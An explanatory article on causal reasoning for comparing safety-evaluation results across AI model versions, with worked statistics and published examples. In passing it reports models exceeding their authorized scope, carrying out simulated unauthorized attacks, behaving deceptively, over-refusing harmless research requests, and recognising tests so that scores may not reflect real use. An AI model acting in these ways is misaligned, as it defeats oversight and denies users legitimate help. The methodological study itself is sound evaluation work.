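# Causal assumptions in comparing AI safety evaluations across model versions

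## What it means to compare two versions of a model

A version comparison compares the same outcome in an older and a newer release of an AI model. Developers of large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, often publish such comparisons when they launch a new version, and outside testers run their own. In safety work the outcome is often a refusal rate, the share of a given kind of request that a model declines. Evaluators measure it by giving the model a set of requests, such as requests for help with fraud, and having a grader (a person or another model) decide whether each reply is a refusal. Two related outcomes are over-refusal, which means declining a harmless request, and harmful completion, which means successfully carrying out a harmful request rather than only attempting it.

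Suppose an older version of a model refuses 65% of the harmful requests in a test and its successor refuses 69%. The successor is also more capable in general, as measured by a proxy such as a composite of knowledge and reasoning benchmarks. The refusal rate may have risen because the developer's safety training improved, or because a more capable model can detect disguised requests that its predecessor missed. The whole gap could also come from a stricter grader or a different system prompt (the standing instructions that a developer places ahead of the user's message).

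Companies use comparisons like this to decide whether to release a model. *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026) relays a Wall Street Journal report that OpenAI held back a model planned for October 2026 after it behaved more deceptively than its predecessor in internal tests. OpenAI has since released a later model, GPT-6.2 Astra, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026). A worse score can justify holding a model back whatever the cause, but a company needs to know the cause to decide what to fix.

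### Four questions behind one gap

Someone who looks at 65% and 69% might be asking any of these:

- Do the scores differ?
- Would swapping the old version for the new one change what users get?
- Did a particular change in training cause the difference?
- Would the two versions still differ if they were equally capable?

Whether the scores differ is a descriptive question about one test, but the answer is still subject to sampling error because a test contains a finite number of requests. If each version answered its own random sample of 1,000 requests, the usual 95% interval around the four-point gap would run from about zero to about eight points. Even a real difference on one test may not reappear on another. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, the launch page for the company's September 2026 flagship, describes an evaluation of whether a model facing a difficult or impossible task goes beyond its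 authorized target. The earlier GPT-5.6 Sol did so 48% of the time and GPT-6 Astra 0%. However, Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns* reports that the UK AI Security Institute, a government testing body, found GPT-6 Astra *more* likely than Sol to carry out simulated, unauthorized supply-chain attacks. Both findings can be true because they concern different scenarios, so any claim about which version oversteps more must specify the scenario.

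The swap question is causal and is the closest to a release decision. It concerns the whole product, including any filters and system prompt the company adds, and the requests people actually send. The four-point gap on the test may be much smaller in the product. If a filter blocks 80% of harmful requests before they reach either version, and the gap on the remaining 20% is still four points, then the gap across all harmful requests is only 0.8 points. The gap could also grow if users send more of the requests on which the versions disagree than the test included.

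A developer planning the next training run may instead want to know whether a new set of refusal examples, added in training the new version, worked. This requires comparing the new version with what it would have been without those examples, a model that nobody released. The published refusal rates on harmful requests, 65% for the old version and 69% for the new one, don't show whether the examples helped. If the new version would have refused 62% of the requests without them, the examples added seven points and everything else that changed between the versions took away three. If it would have refused 70%, the examples lowered the refusal rate by a point, even though switching to the new version raised it by four.

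People ask the equal-capability question when they suspect that a safety score partly measures capability. If the four-point difference disappears between versions of equal capability, the developer's safety work may have contributed little, though this conclusion needs further assumptions. This is the hardest of the four questions to make precise, because no one has a copy of the new version with the old version's capability.

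### The effect of a change

Statisticians define the effect of a change as the difference between two outcomes, one with the change and one without it. They call these potential outcomes, since at most one of them may ever happen. For a harmful request *i*, let Yᵢ(new) be 1 if the new version would refuse it and 0 if not, and let Yᵢ(old) be the same for the old version. The effect of the swap on that request is Yᵢ(new) − Yᵢ(old), and the average effect over the test is

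E[Y(new) − Y(old)] = 0.69 − 0.65 = 0.04,

where E stands for the average over requests, and where both versions faced the same requests under the same test setup (everything in an evaluation except the model). Frauen, Brockschmidt and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Methods for LLM Development and Evaluation*, write the general form as E[Y(a) − Y(a′)], with *a* and *a′* standing for any two choices that a developer could make about a system: two prompt templates, two mixtures of training data, two models to which a query might go.

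Two versions of a model can have similar refusal rates but treat many individual requests differently. Suppose that, out of 100 requests, both versions refuse 60, both answer 26, only the new version refuses nine, and only the old version refuses five. The new version refuses 69 requests and the old version refuses 65, but switching versions changes the outcome of 14 requests, five of them for the worse.

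In medicine, a patient either takes a drug or does not, so one of the two potential outcomes is always missing. An evaluator with access to both versions of a model can give each the same request and see both outcomes. Replies vary randomly, but she can reduce the effect of this by repeating the request. This makes the effect of switching versions on a fixed test unusually easy to measure by the standards of causal inference. The effect is harder to measure from a product's logs, because each request usually went to only one version and the other's response is unknown.

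It runs out altogether for the training question. König, Pawelczyk and colleagues (2026), in *Validity Threats for Foundation Model Research*, define the effect of a change in training as

τ(a, y; ψ) = E[y(a) | ψ] − E[y(∅) | ψ].

Here ψ is a training recipe, which includes every controllable part of training, from the architecture and data to the random seeds. *a* is a change to that recipe, y(a) is the outcome with the change, and y(∅) is the outcome without it. In the running example, ψ would be the new version's recipe minus the refusal examples, *a* would be adding them, and y(∅) would be the unknown value given above as 62% or 70%. The older version's 65% does not measure y(∅), because that version came from another recipe. Observing both outcomes requires training two models whose recipes differ only in *a*, which costs too much at the scale of the leading models. Cheaper substitutes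 depend on assumptions that can invalidate the result if they fail, and König and colleagues call these assumptions validity threats.

More data does not always help with a missing outcome. Frauen and colleagues call an effect identifiable if the available data and stated assumptions could determine its size. In their example, a test uses a model as its judge, the judge favours long responses, and no unbiased human labels exist. Judging more responses then gives a more precise estimate of the wrong quantity. A refusal grader could fail in the same way. If it tends to count long, heavily qualified answers as refusals, and the new version writes longer answers, part of the four-point difference reflects the change in length, and testing ten thousand more requests will not correct for it.

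### A version is a bundle of changes

A new version of a model usually differs from the old one in several ways, so it is not a single treatment. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) for GPT-6 Astra attributes the model's better alignment to improvements ranging from the composition of the pre-training data (the text used in the first stage of training) to the grading in reinforcement learning, a later stage that rewards the model for how it performs tasks. OpenAI also used new training techniques against jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's safety training, and trained Astra to refuse more readily when a user has been flagged as potentially high risk. It describes Astra as the most capable model it had broadly deployed.

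So we can't tell from the fall from 48% to 0% in OpenAI's scope evaluation alone which of these changes caused it. The change of model may not even account for the whole fall. OpenAI says that Sol ran without production safeguards but doesn't say in the same sentence whether Astra did too. If the safeguards differed, the comparison mixes a change of model with a change of test setup.

A model version can change while its name stays the same. The blogger thezvi, in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, quotes OpenAI's system card, the document of test results that accompanies a release. According to the card, OpenAI adjusted the refusal boundaries of both GPT-6.2 models after it saw their resistance to jailbreaks get worse. Tests run before and after that adjustment therefore measure two different models with the same name. Capability also changed in this release, according to OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2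 Astra and Sol*, which claims better results on demanding tasks with fewer output tokens, the units of text that a model produces.

Bundling doesn't complicate the swap question, because users receive the whole bundle. It is the central difficulty for the training question, where one change can also push several outcomes in opposite directions. GPT-6.1 Astra had improved on "model laziness", the tendency to slack off when a task gets hard, but had fallen short on staying within its authorization. Mint presents this as a choice OpenAI faced between a more persistent model and one that keeps within its limits. That causal explanation is plausible, but the two scores alone do not establish it, since separate parts of the bundle could have produced them.

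### Causal diagrams

A causal diagram is a graph whose arrows state which variables someone assumes to affect which others directly. A missing arrow is an assumption as well, and usually the bolder one, because it rules out any direct effect whatever. For the running case a minimal diagram has three variables and three arrows:

version → capability → refusal  
version → refusal

In this diagram, capability is a mediator, a variable through which the change under study affects the outcome. For example, the new version might refuse a chemistry question presented as homework because it is better at recognising that the question is a request for a poison. Frauen and colleagues give another example, a system that retrieves documents before it answers. A change to how the system retrieves documents affects the answer through the documents it retrieves.

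The total effect of the swap, here the four points, is its effect along every path. A direct effect is the part that remains when a named mediator is held fixed. If Y(new, m) is the outcome of the new version with its capability set to level *m*, the direct effect at that level is E[Y(new, m) − Y(old, m)]. The phrase "direct effect of the new version" is therefore undefined unless it names a mediator. The direct effect can also vary with *m*. For example, two versions might behave alike at low capability, where neither recognises a disguised request, but differ at high capability. Calculating how much of the four points remains at equal capability requires assumptions beyond the two scores.

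A confounder is a common cause of the change and the outcome. The standard example in research on existing models is calendar time. König and colleagues note that newer model families reach a given benchmark score with much less computation. Better architectures could explain this, but developers have also come to tune their training data towards the tasks in benchmarks. Release date affects both the architecture and the data, so architecture and scores would be correlated even if architecture had no effect on scores. The same problem arises when someone compares fifty public models to see whether a safety-training method raises refusal rates, if recent models use the method more often and also differ from older ones in many other ways.

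Product logs have their own confounders. Frauen and colleagues describe a router, a component that selects the model for each query. If the router sends harder queries to the larger model, that model can look worse in the logs than it is, because query difficulty affects both the choice of model and the result. A laboratory test removes this source of confounding because the evaluator chooses which version answers each query, and nothing about the query influences her choice.

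The usual remedy is adjustment, which means comparing outcomes at equal values of another variable. An analyst can do this by matching cases, splitting them into groups (for example, by query difficulty), or fitting a regression. But she can only adjust for what she can observe, and König and colleagues point out that companies routinely keep secret even the parameter counts of their proprietary models.

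Adjusting for a variable can also introduce bias, most clearly when the variable is a collider, meaning that two other variables both affect it. Conditioning on a collider, by adjusting for it or selecting cases on it, makes its two causes associated even if they are otherwise unrelated. Suppose capability and refusal are unrelated among 400 candidate models, with 100 models for each combination of high or low capability and high or low refusal rate. If companies release every candidate except those that are low on both, all 100 released low-capability models have high refusal rates, but only 100 of the 200 released high-capability models do. A researcher who studied only released models would conclude that capability reduces refusal, although the release decisions created the whole pattern. The shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra shows that some models do go unreleased because of safety tests. If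 capability also affects these decisions, every dataset of released models has some of this selection bias.

Adjusting for a confounder removes a distortion, adjusting for a mediator removes part of the effect, and adjusting for a collider creates an association that was not there. The same table of scores can fit all three diagrams. If capability and refusal rates rise together across many models, an analyst cannot tell from the correlation whether capability causes refusal, whether a richer training set raises both, or whether the way the sample was selected links them. The analyst has to draw the diagram's arrows from knowledge of how the developers trained and selected the models, and equally careful analysts may draw different diagrams and so adjust for different variables.

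### Two meanings of "baseline"

Evaluators use "adjusting for the baseline" to describe two different operations. The baseline can be the older version's score on the safety outcome, here 65%, or a model's general capability, as in the complaint that a safety benchmark merely tracks "baseline ability". We use *baseline score* only for the older version's safety score and call general capability *capability*.

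A comparison can use the baseline score in two ways. A change score subtracts it from the new score, so a model that goes from 65% to 69% has a change score of 4 points. A baseline-adjusted comparison compares the new scores of models that started from equal baseline scores, usually with a regression called ANCOVA (analysis of covariance). This adjustment is useful because a model at 65% has 35 points left to gain, while a model at 95% has only five. But a single pair of versions has only one baseline score, so baseline adjustment needs several models or several categories of request.

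The two meanings are easier to tell apart by timing than by wording. The older version scored 65% before anyone made the changes that produced its successor, so those changes cannot have affected that score, and the score cannot mediate their effect. The new version's capability resulted from the changes, so adjusting for it may remove part of their effect on the refusal rate, whereas adjusting for the older version's score cannot.

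## Giving both versions the same test

The simplest way to learn the effect of swapping one model version for another is to send both the same requests under the same test setup. Any difference in results too large to be chance is then an effect of the swap, which includes any changes the developer never announced.

The measured effect is also specific to the requests and setup used, and another test can give a very different result. Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released in February 2026, refused 0.68% of harmless requests about sensitive subjects in a standard set and 0.04% in a newer set, according to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026). In *RefusalBench*, Weidener, Brkić and colleagues (2026) found that the same model refused 33.3% of harmless requests for help with protein design.

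### Counting disagreements

In the running example, the versions disagree on 14 requests in 100. The new version alone refuses nine of these and the old version alone refuses five, which accounts for the whole four-point gap. Statisticians call these disagreements discordant pairs.

Let *b* be the number of requests that only the new version refuses, *c* the number that only the old version refuses, and *n* the number of requests on the test. The gap and its standard error are

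d = (b − c)/n

SE(d) = √(b + c − (b − c)²/n) / n.

With 1,000 requests in the same proportions, b is 90 and c is 50. The gap is still four points, and the 95% interval runs from 1.7 to 6.3 points. Two separate samples of 1,000 requests gave an interval from about zero to about eight. Pairing narrows the interval because some requests are easier to refuse than others, and this variation cancels out when both versions get the same requests.

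McNemar's test checks whether the disagreements go more often in one direction. If both versions were equally inclined to refuse, each discordant pair would be equally likely to fall in either direction, like a coin toss. In 14 tosses, a split at least as uneven as nine to five occurs 42% of the time, so 100 requests are too few to show that the versions differ. For larger counts b and c, the usual statistic is (b − c)²/(b + c), which exceeds 3.84 by chance alone only 5% of the time. With counts of 90 and 50, it is 11.4. Adding a thousand requests that both versions refuse would shrink the gap in percentage points but would not change this statistic.

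Replies vary from one run to the next, so a pair can be discordant even when both versions treat the request the same way. Suppose each version has an even chance of refusing each of 20 borderline requests. If each version replies once to each request, they will disagree on about ten. These disagreements fall equally in both directions on average, so they don't bias the gap, but they make b + c overstate how many requests the swap affects. Running the old version twice on the same requests shows how much of the disagreement is noise.

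Evaluators reduce the noise by collecting several replies to each request. If they collect *m* replies from each version, the variance of the estimated gap is

Var(d) = (V + W/m)/n.

V measures how much the true difference between the versions varies from request to request, and W is the noise in a single pair of replies. If V = 0.04, W = 0.10 and there are 1,000 requests, the standard error is 1.2 percentage points with one reply per request and 0.8 with five. Adding more replies per request can't bring it below 0.6. To reduce it further, an evaluator who wants to generalise to other requests of the same kind needs more requests.

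### Three versions of Claude Opus

Weidener and colleagues built their test from 47 protein-design tasks. Each task comes in three forms that differ in the target protein, which makes 141 prompts (the texts that go to the model). The benign form concerns a human protein. The borderline form concerns a protein from a priority pathogen or from an organism that requires a high-containment laboratory, and the dual-use form concerns a toxin or a protein from one of the most tightly regulated pathogens. In May 2026 the researchers sent every prompt five times to each of 19 models, with one fixed system prompt, and a panel of three other models graded the replies. Three of the 19 were successive versions of Claude Opus, with these refusal rates:

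| Prompts | Opus 4.5 | Opus 4.6 | Opus 4.7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benign | 32.9% | 33.3% | 76.6% |
| Borderline | 91.9% | 91.5% | 96.2% |
| Dual-use | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| All | 75.0% | 75.0% | 90.9% |

Between Opus 4.5 and 4.6, the verdict differed in six of 703 matched pairs of replies, three in each direction. Between 4.6 and 4.7, it changed to a refusal in 112 pairs and from a refusal in one. McNemar's statistic, with a small correction because counts are whole numbers, is (112 − 1 − 1)²/113, or 107.

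That figure overstates the evidence, because five replies to one prompt aren't five independent observations, and pairing the third reply from one version with the third from the other is arbitrary. Taking the majority verdict on each prompt is safer. By that count, Opus 4.7 refused 23 prompts that Opus 4.6 answered and answered none that Opus 4.6 refused. If the two versions were equally likely to refuse, the chance of a split this lopsided would be 2 × 0.5²³, or about one in four million, so the conclusion still holds.

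The cause of the rise at Opus 4.7 is less clear. Weidener and colleagues sent their prompts through Anthropic's API, the interface developers use to access its models, so they tested each model together with any filters around it. Their graders recorded safety policy as the stated reason for 2,218 of the 2,223 refusals by Anthropic's models. The researchers take this as a sign that the refusals were a few standard messages rather than case-by-case reasoning by the model. Opus 4.5 and 4.6 disagreed in only six of 703 pairs, which fits that reading, since freely written replies would probably vary more. The rise could therefore come from a stricter filter, the model's training, or both. A developer who wants to reverse the change needs to know which, although a company choosing an API does not.

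Weidener and colleagues call the change a regression in calibration and no improvement in safety. Their measure is Youden's J, here the refusal rate on dual-use prompts minus the rate on benign ones, which fell from 0.667 to 0.234. The claim of a regression is well supported, since 21 of the 23 newly refused prompts were benign. But the test couldn't have shown an improvement in safety, because Opus 4.5 and 4.6 already refused every dual-use prompt and every prompt in a separate set of 15 that any model ought to refuse. Opus 4.7 might, for example, resist disguised requests better than its predecessors, but Weidener and colleagues acknowledge that they didn't test resistance to attack.

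The overall rise of about 16 points also depends on the mix of prompts. It is the equally weighted average of the rises on the three kinds of prompt, which were 43.3, 4.7 and 0 points. If 90% of a laboratory's requests were benign and the other two kinds made up 5% each, the same rates would imply an overall rise of about 39 points.

The paper defines its headline refusal measure inconsistently, sometimes counting evasive replies and sometimes empty or off-topic ones. This cannot affect the dual-use row, where every Opus reply was a direct refusal. The researchers also tried four other system prompts on a subset of the test, and Opus 4.7 refused between 83.3% and 100% of benign prompts. They didn't test Opus 4.5 or 4.6 this way, so it is unknown whether the gap between the versions would change with the system prompt.

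### Retesting models on persuasion

In August 2025 the AI safety group FAR.AI published a test of whether models will try to persuade someone of a given claim, ranging from harmless opinions to support for terrorism. The test measures attempts, whether or not they would convince anyone. *Revisiting Frontier LLMs' Attempts to Persuade on Extreme Topics* (Kowal, Timm and colleagues, 2026) applied it to newer models and found that OpenAI's GPT-5.1 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 made almost no attempts on clearly harmful topics, while Google's Gemini 3 Pro complied with almost every request. The older Gemini 2.5 Pro had attempted persuasion in 35% of cases on the same topics.

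The Gemini result depends on a setting that controls how much the model reasons before it replies. Gemini 3 Pro's attempt rate on harmful topics was about 90% at the low setting and about 25% at the high setting, compared with 35% for its predecessor, Gemini 2.5 Pro. Whether the newer version is worse therefore depends on the setting used for the comparison, and the retest includes no figures for Gemini 2.5 Pro at different settings. GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.5 stayed near zero at every setting. Wording mattered less. Gemini 3 Pro still made the attempt 75% of the time after the researchers removed two sentences from the prompt, one describing a research study and one urging the model to persuade as if its life depended on it.

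The result of the comparison also depends on which older model is used. Kowal and colleagues found that Google had changed the model behind Gemini 2.5 Pro several times in a year, and that the rate of harmful attempts varied widely between those releases. Some of them are no longer available, so an evaluator may be unable to repeat the comparison under a new setting.

### When the test changes too

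Developers revise their tests, often because recent models get nearly everything right. Suppose that a company publishes a safety score of 88% for its old model and, a year later, 86% for the new one on a revised and harder test. The score is the share of harmful requests that the model handles safely. The published figures show a fall of two points. Now suppose that someone runs both models on both tests:

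| | Old test | New test |
|---|---|---|
| Old model | 88 | 80 |
| New model | 91 | 86 |

The new model is three points better than the old model on the old test and six points better on the new test. The published comparison is between the old model's score on the old test (88) and the new model's score on the new test (86), so it combines the change of model with the change of test.

This is a two-by-two design, and one equation describes all four scores. Let N be 1 for the new model and 0 for the old, and let T be 1 for the new test and 0 for the old. Then

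score = 88 + 3N − 8T + 3NT.

The 3 in front of N is the effect of the new model on the old test, and the −8 is the effect of the new test on the old model. The last term is the interaction, the amount by which the effect of the new model differs between the tests:

(86 − 80) − (91 − 88) = 3.

The published change is the sum of all three, 3 − 8 + 3 = −2. Someone who has only the published scores, 88 and 86, has one equation with three unknowns and can't separate them, however precise the scores are.

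The interaction also means that there is no unique way to divide the fall between the model and the test. If the test is changed first, it contributes −8 and the model contributes +6. If the model is changed first, it contributes +3 and the test contributes −5. Both divisions are correct, and they would agree only if the interaction were zero.

Filling in one more cell is often enough. If the company runs the old model on the new test, it gets the 80 and can say that the new model is six points better on the test it now uses. It doesn't need the 91 unless it wants to know whether the old test would also show an improvement.

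Interactions are harder to estimate than simple differences because they combine four noisy scores instead of two. If each score came from its own sample of 1,000 requests, the 95% interval around the three-point interaction would run from about −1 to 7. The size of the interaction also depends on the scale. In percentage points, the new model's advantage doubles from three on the old test to six on the new one. As a proportional reduction in failures, it grows only from 25% (a drop from 12% to 9%) to 30% (a drop from 20% to 14%), which is hardly any interaction.

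### Changed tests in published evaluations

Anthropic's 2026 system cards mostly avoid the diagonal comparison. The card for Opus 4.6 notes that scores for older models differ from those in earlier cards because the company had added prompts and languages, and it gives the older models new scores on the enlarged test. It also reports a real two-by-two for over-refusal, using the standard set of harmless requests and an experimental, harder one:

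| | Standard set | Harder set |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.09% | 8.50% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.83% | 0.83% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.68% | 0.04% |

Opus 4.6 refused fewer harmless requests than its direct predecessor on both sets, by 0.15 points on one and 0.79 on the other. Compared with Sonnet 4.5, which is from a cheaper line of models, Opus 4.6 looks more prone to over-refusal on the standard set and far less prone to it on the harder set.

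The harder set consists of machine-written prompts with elaborate justifications or academic framing. It is only in English, while the standard set covers seven languages, and it leaves out high-yield explosives, a subject on which Opus 4.6 was more cautious. Anthropic attributes the reversal mainly to the justifications, which Sonnet 4.5 tended to treat as attempts to fake legitimacy. The card's figures support this. On the English part of the standard set, Sonnet 4.5 refused only 0.04% of requests, and leaving out one subject could hardly raise that to 8.50%, so the prompts must account for nearly all of the rise in Sonnet's refusals.

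Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Sonnet 5, from June, shows that adding a system prompt can reverse the comparison between the model and its immediate predecessor, Sonnet 4.6. The card gives the share of harmful requests that each model answered harmlessly, both through the API without a system prompt and with the system prompt for claude.ai, Anthropic's consumer product. Without a system prompt, Sonnet 5 scored 96.65% and Sonnet 4.6 scored 97.71%. With it, Sonnet 5 scored 99.20% and Sonnet 4.6 scored 98.29%. Switching to Sonnet 5 would therefore lower the share of harmless answers by about one point for a developer who uses the API without a system prompt, and raise it by about one point for a person who uses claude.ai. Both gaps are well outside the margins of error.

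The second setup used what the card describes as a near-final version of Sonnet 5's system prompt, and it is unclear whether Sonnet 4.6 ran with the same prompt. If it did, the comparison isolates the effect of changing the model; otherwise, it compares two products, each a model with its own prompt. The system prompt also raised Sonnet 5's over-refusal rate from 0.59% to 1.54%. Sonnet 4.6's rate was lower in both setups, at 0.40% without a system prompt and 0.99% with one.

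In the same card, Anthropic left some cells of the table empty. It had revised its multi-turn test on tracking and surveillance, in which a simulated user pursues a harmful aim over a whole conversation, but couldn't run the revised test on two of its other models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, because it had withdrawn both after a US export control directive. Anthropic also changed the investigator in its automated behavioural audit, the model that plays the user and sets up the scenarios. It believed the new investigator made the audit more realistic, but said the results were no longer comparable with its earlier ones for Mythos 5, so it printed no comparison. That was the right choice, because copying in the old score would have compared models that took different versions of the test.

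A change of grader can affect some models and not others. When Weidener and colleagues tested other system prompts, two of their three usual graders were unavailable. One replacement gave the label "non-responsive" to 58.1% of the replies it judged, although many contained long technical answers. Counting that label as a refusal would have inflated the refusal rates of other companies' models but barely changed those of Anthropic's models, because the API's filter had produced most of their refusals and those never reached the graders. The researchers dropped the label from their count. Otherwise, the new grader would have changed the gaps between models as well as their scores.

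A test that requires the model to act, rather than only answer, also needs a harness, which is software that passes the model each observation, manages its memory and carries out its actions. Suppose a new model scores 60% on a standard harness and 90% on one built around its developer's own tools. Both scores come from the same model, so the 30-point difference doesn't measure progress between versions. If the old model scored 55% on the standard harness, the new model's gain on that harness is five points. The 90% may better describe what a customer with the developer's tools would get, but comparing it with the old model would require the old model's score with its own best tools.

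### The same name on a later date

Even an unchanged test can mislead if the evaluator runs the two versions at different times. Marshall, Medeiros and colleagues (2026), in *BioTIER*, tested 52 models on 398 dangerous biological requests that models should refuse and 144 safe ones that they should answer. They reran four of the models on 2 July 2026, only weeks after the first run, with identical prompts and grading and ten replies to each prompt both times. The models correctly refused these shares of the dangerous requests:

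| Model | May | July |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 45.5% | 73.5% |
| GPT-5.5 | 67.2% | 52.3% |
| Grok 4.20 | 80.2% | 68.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 94.9% | 95.0% |

With ten replies per prompt, chance is an unlikely explanation for shifts of 12 to 28 points. The graders were also commercial models and might have changed too, but a stricter or looser panel would tend to move every score in the same direction, and here one rose while two fell. For Gemini, there is also direct evidence that a safeguard changed, because Google's API produced none of its refusals in May and almost all of them in July. On the safe requests, none of the four models' scores moved by more than about two points.

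Suppose Google released a successor to Gemini 3.1 Pro that refused 65% of the dangerous requests in July. The successor would look almost 20 points better than Gemini 3.1 Pro if compared with the older model's May score, but 8.5 points worse if compared with its July score. The date of the run affects this comparison in the same way as the change of test did in the two-by-two. Marshall and colleagues warn that such drift complicates any comparison of models tested on different days.

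Evaluators can give both versions the same test by rerunning the old version alongside the new one. This compares the versions as they are now, which is what someone deciding whether to switch today needs. It will not show the effect of the original release if the developer has since changed the old version's safeguards. Companies rarely announce such changes, but an evaluator can sometimes detect them by analyzing the pattern of individual answers with item response theory, a statistical model of test results.

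### When one version recognises the test

Two model versions can start a multi-turn test with the same prompt, on the same day and under the same settings, and still not take the same test, because the simulated user's later messages depend on the model's replies. This isn't necessarily a flaw, since a real user would also respond to what the model wrote, but it makes the result depend partly on how the simulated user behaves.

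A newer version may also have been trained on the test. FAR.AI has published the code for its persuasion test, so the training data of any model trained after August 2025 could include its prompts or close imitations of them. There is no evidence that this explains the improvement in GPT-5.1 or Claude Opus 4.5, but it can't be ruled out when the test is public. Marshall and colleagues see the same risk for their own benchmark and have held back some prompts to detect it. A separate problem arises when the developer chooses prompts because the old version failed on them, which is covered with the comparison of versions that start from different scores.

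The hardest case to deal with is a newer version that more often recognises an evaluation as one. Suppose both versions refuse 65% of harmful requests when they take them for real and 90% when they recognise a test. The old version never recognises the test, and the new one does so for 16% of the prompts. The old version then scores 65%, and the new one scores

0.16 × 90% + 0.84 × 65% = 69%.

This reproduces the whole four-point gap of the running example, even though users who switched versions would see no difference. Swapping versions does change the test result, but through a path that hardly exists outside the test: version → recognising a test → refusal. More prompts of the same kind would only measure the 69% more precisely. In psychological testing terms, the test lacks measurement invariance, because a given score does not mean the same thing for both versions.

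Evidence from 2026 suggests that recognition of tests differs between versions. In the audit of Claude Sonnet 5, Anthropic found clear signs of such recognition in about 6% of transcripts, mostly in the most extreme scenarios. In one, the model's reasoning described the setting as a simulated environment for evaluating an AI agent. The company calls this a substantial increase over earlier models. It also says that Sonnet 5's internal representations seem largely to distinguish evaluations from real use, but that the effects on behaviour have so far been modest.

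If recognising the test changed the model's behaviour only in the 6% of transcripts where the model mentioned it, recognition could shift the rate of any behaviour in that audit by at most six points. This rough bound is small compared with the jump in refusals at Opus 4.7 but larger than the one-point differences between Sonnet 4.6 and Sonnet 5. It fails if the model responds to signs of a test without mentioning them, which the finding about internal representations makes plausible. The 6% also comes from an audit full of extreme scenarios, so the rate might be much lower in a test made of ordinary requests.

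An evaluator with access to a model's internals can test for the effect more directly by suppressing the internal representations associated with being evaluated and running the same scenarios again. Anthropic used this method on Opus 4.6. Running the experiment on a single version estimates how much recognising the test changes that version's behaviour. Comparing two versions requires running it on both, because the bias depends on how often each version recognises the test and how much its behaviour then changes. Outside evaluators usually can't do this with commercial models, because companies seldom give them access to the internals.

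## Attributing the difference to a change in training

A new version bundles many changes, so the effect of switching to it doesn't show what any one of them did. In a causal diagram, the trouble starts with the release date:

release date → architecture → refusal  
release date → training data → refusal  
release date → safety training → refusal  
release date → benchmark preparation → refusal

Release date here stands for everything a developer has learned or acquired by the time it trains a model. Benchmark preparation is any training that makes a model better at a particular kind of test, whether or not the developer intended it. Capability could be a separate variable in the diagram, since architecture and data both affect it.

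Comparing models that share a release date but had different safety training would remove much of the influence of the other three paths. A developer's successive flagship models don't allow this comparison, because every model trained with the old method was released earlier. Statisticians call this a failure of positivity, the requirement that every treatment of interest occurs among the cases an analyst compares. The developer can fix it by training a version of the new model with the old safety method.

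### The safe-completions experiment

*From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues, 2025) describes such a pair, which OpenAI trained to test a new safety method. OpenAI had trained earlier models, including o3, to judge from a request whether to comply or refuse, which made them sensitive to wording. For example, o3 fully answered a technically worded request for details about igniting a pyrotechnic device but refused a blunter request for the same details.

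Safe-completion training scores the reply instead. In the reinforcement learning stage, the reward is

r = h × s,

where *h* is helpfulness and *s* is safety, each between 0 and 1. A full answer to a dangerous request earns nothing, because its safety score is zero. A bare refusal is safe but earns little, and a refusal that offers harmless alternatives earns more. A model trained this way may refuse less often and still give out less dangerous information, so its refusal rate alone could hide an improvement. Yuan and colleagues therefore measured the safety and helpfulness of the replies.

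The comparison used two pairs of models. The controlled pair had a training setup like that of o4-mini, an OpenAI reasoning model. Its two models had the same architecture, pre-training data and amount of safety training, and were meant to differ only in safety-training method. The production pair was o3 and its successor GPT-5 Thinking, which also differ in architecture, training data and general capability.

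Each model answered four times each of about 9,000 safety-related prompts from ChatGPT users, and another model graded the replies. In the controlled pair, safe-completion training improved safety on dual-use prompts, where the user's intent is unclear. Safety stayed about the same on benign and malicious prompts, apart from a small decline on malicious prompts about illicit activity. In the production pair, GPT-5 Thinking was safer than o3 on all three kinds of prompt, by 9 percentage points on dual-use prompts and 10 on malicious ones.

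Human reviewers then compared replies to 2,000 prompts about illicit activity, without seeing OpenAI's safety policy:

| Human ratings | Controlled pair: refusal training → safe-completion | Production pair: o3 → GPT-5 Thinking |
|---|---|---|
| Replies rated safe | 87% → 90% | 85% → 90% |
| Mean safety rating, 0 to 3 | 2.51 → 2.57 | 2.46 → 2.59 |
| Judged the more helpful of the two | 30% → 53% | 32% → 56% |
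| Change in replies rated clearly unsafe | down 33% | down 50% |

The two pairs agree less well on biology. On 620 prompts related to biological risk, the controlled models were equally safe, and safe-completion training raised helpfulness by about half a point on a four-point scale. But GPT-5 Thinking was more helpful and substantially safer than o3. Its unsafe replies were also milder, with 14.7% posing moderate or high harm, compared with 42.7% of o3's. Either other changes in GPT-5 made it safer on these prompts, or safe-completion training works better in GPT-5 than in the smaller experiment.

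### What the agreement supports

The controlled pair is good evidence that the new training method caused the improvement in a model like o4-mini. But the experiment compared only one model per method, and training twice with the same recipe can produce slightly different models. Suppose the share of safe replies varied across runs of the same recipe with a standard deviation of two percentage points. The gap between two runs would then have a standard deviation of √2 × 2, or about 2.8 points, and a three-point gap like the one in the human ratings could easily be chance. Collecting more ratings would not help, because they would still come from the same two models.

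The method also combines the new reward with examples that teach the model three kinds of response (a direct answer, a safe partial answer, and a refusal that redirects the user). OpenAI had also revised its policy on illicit requests, so that a reply breaks the policy if it would materially help someone cause harm. It is unclear whether the refusal-trained model was trained on the old policy or the new one. If it was trained on the old one, the comparison measures the effect of the policy change as well as that of the reward.

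The automatic grader's helpfulness scores need care even in the controlled pair, because they are averages over safe replies only, and the two models gave safe replies to different prompts. Suppose a model gives 80 safe replies with a mean helpfulness of 3.0, and its successor repeats those 80 and adds ten safe but partial answers that score 2.0. The average falls to 2.9, although none of the original 80 replies became less helpful. This is the selection problem that colliders cause, and it can arise even in a perfect experiment. The human judgements of helpfulness avoid it because they cover all the replies, and they also favour safe-completion training by a wide margin.

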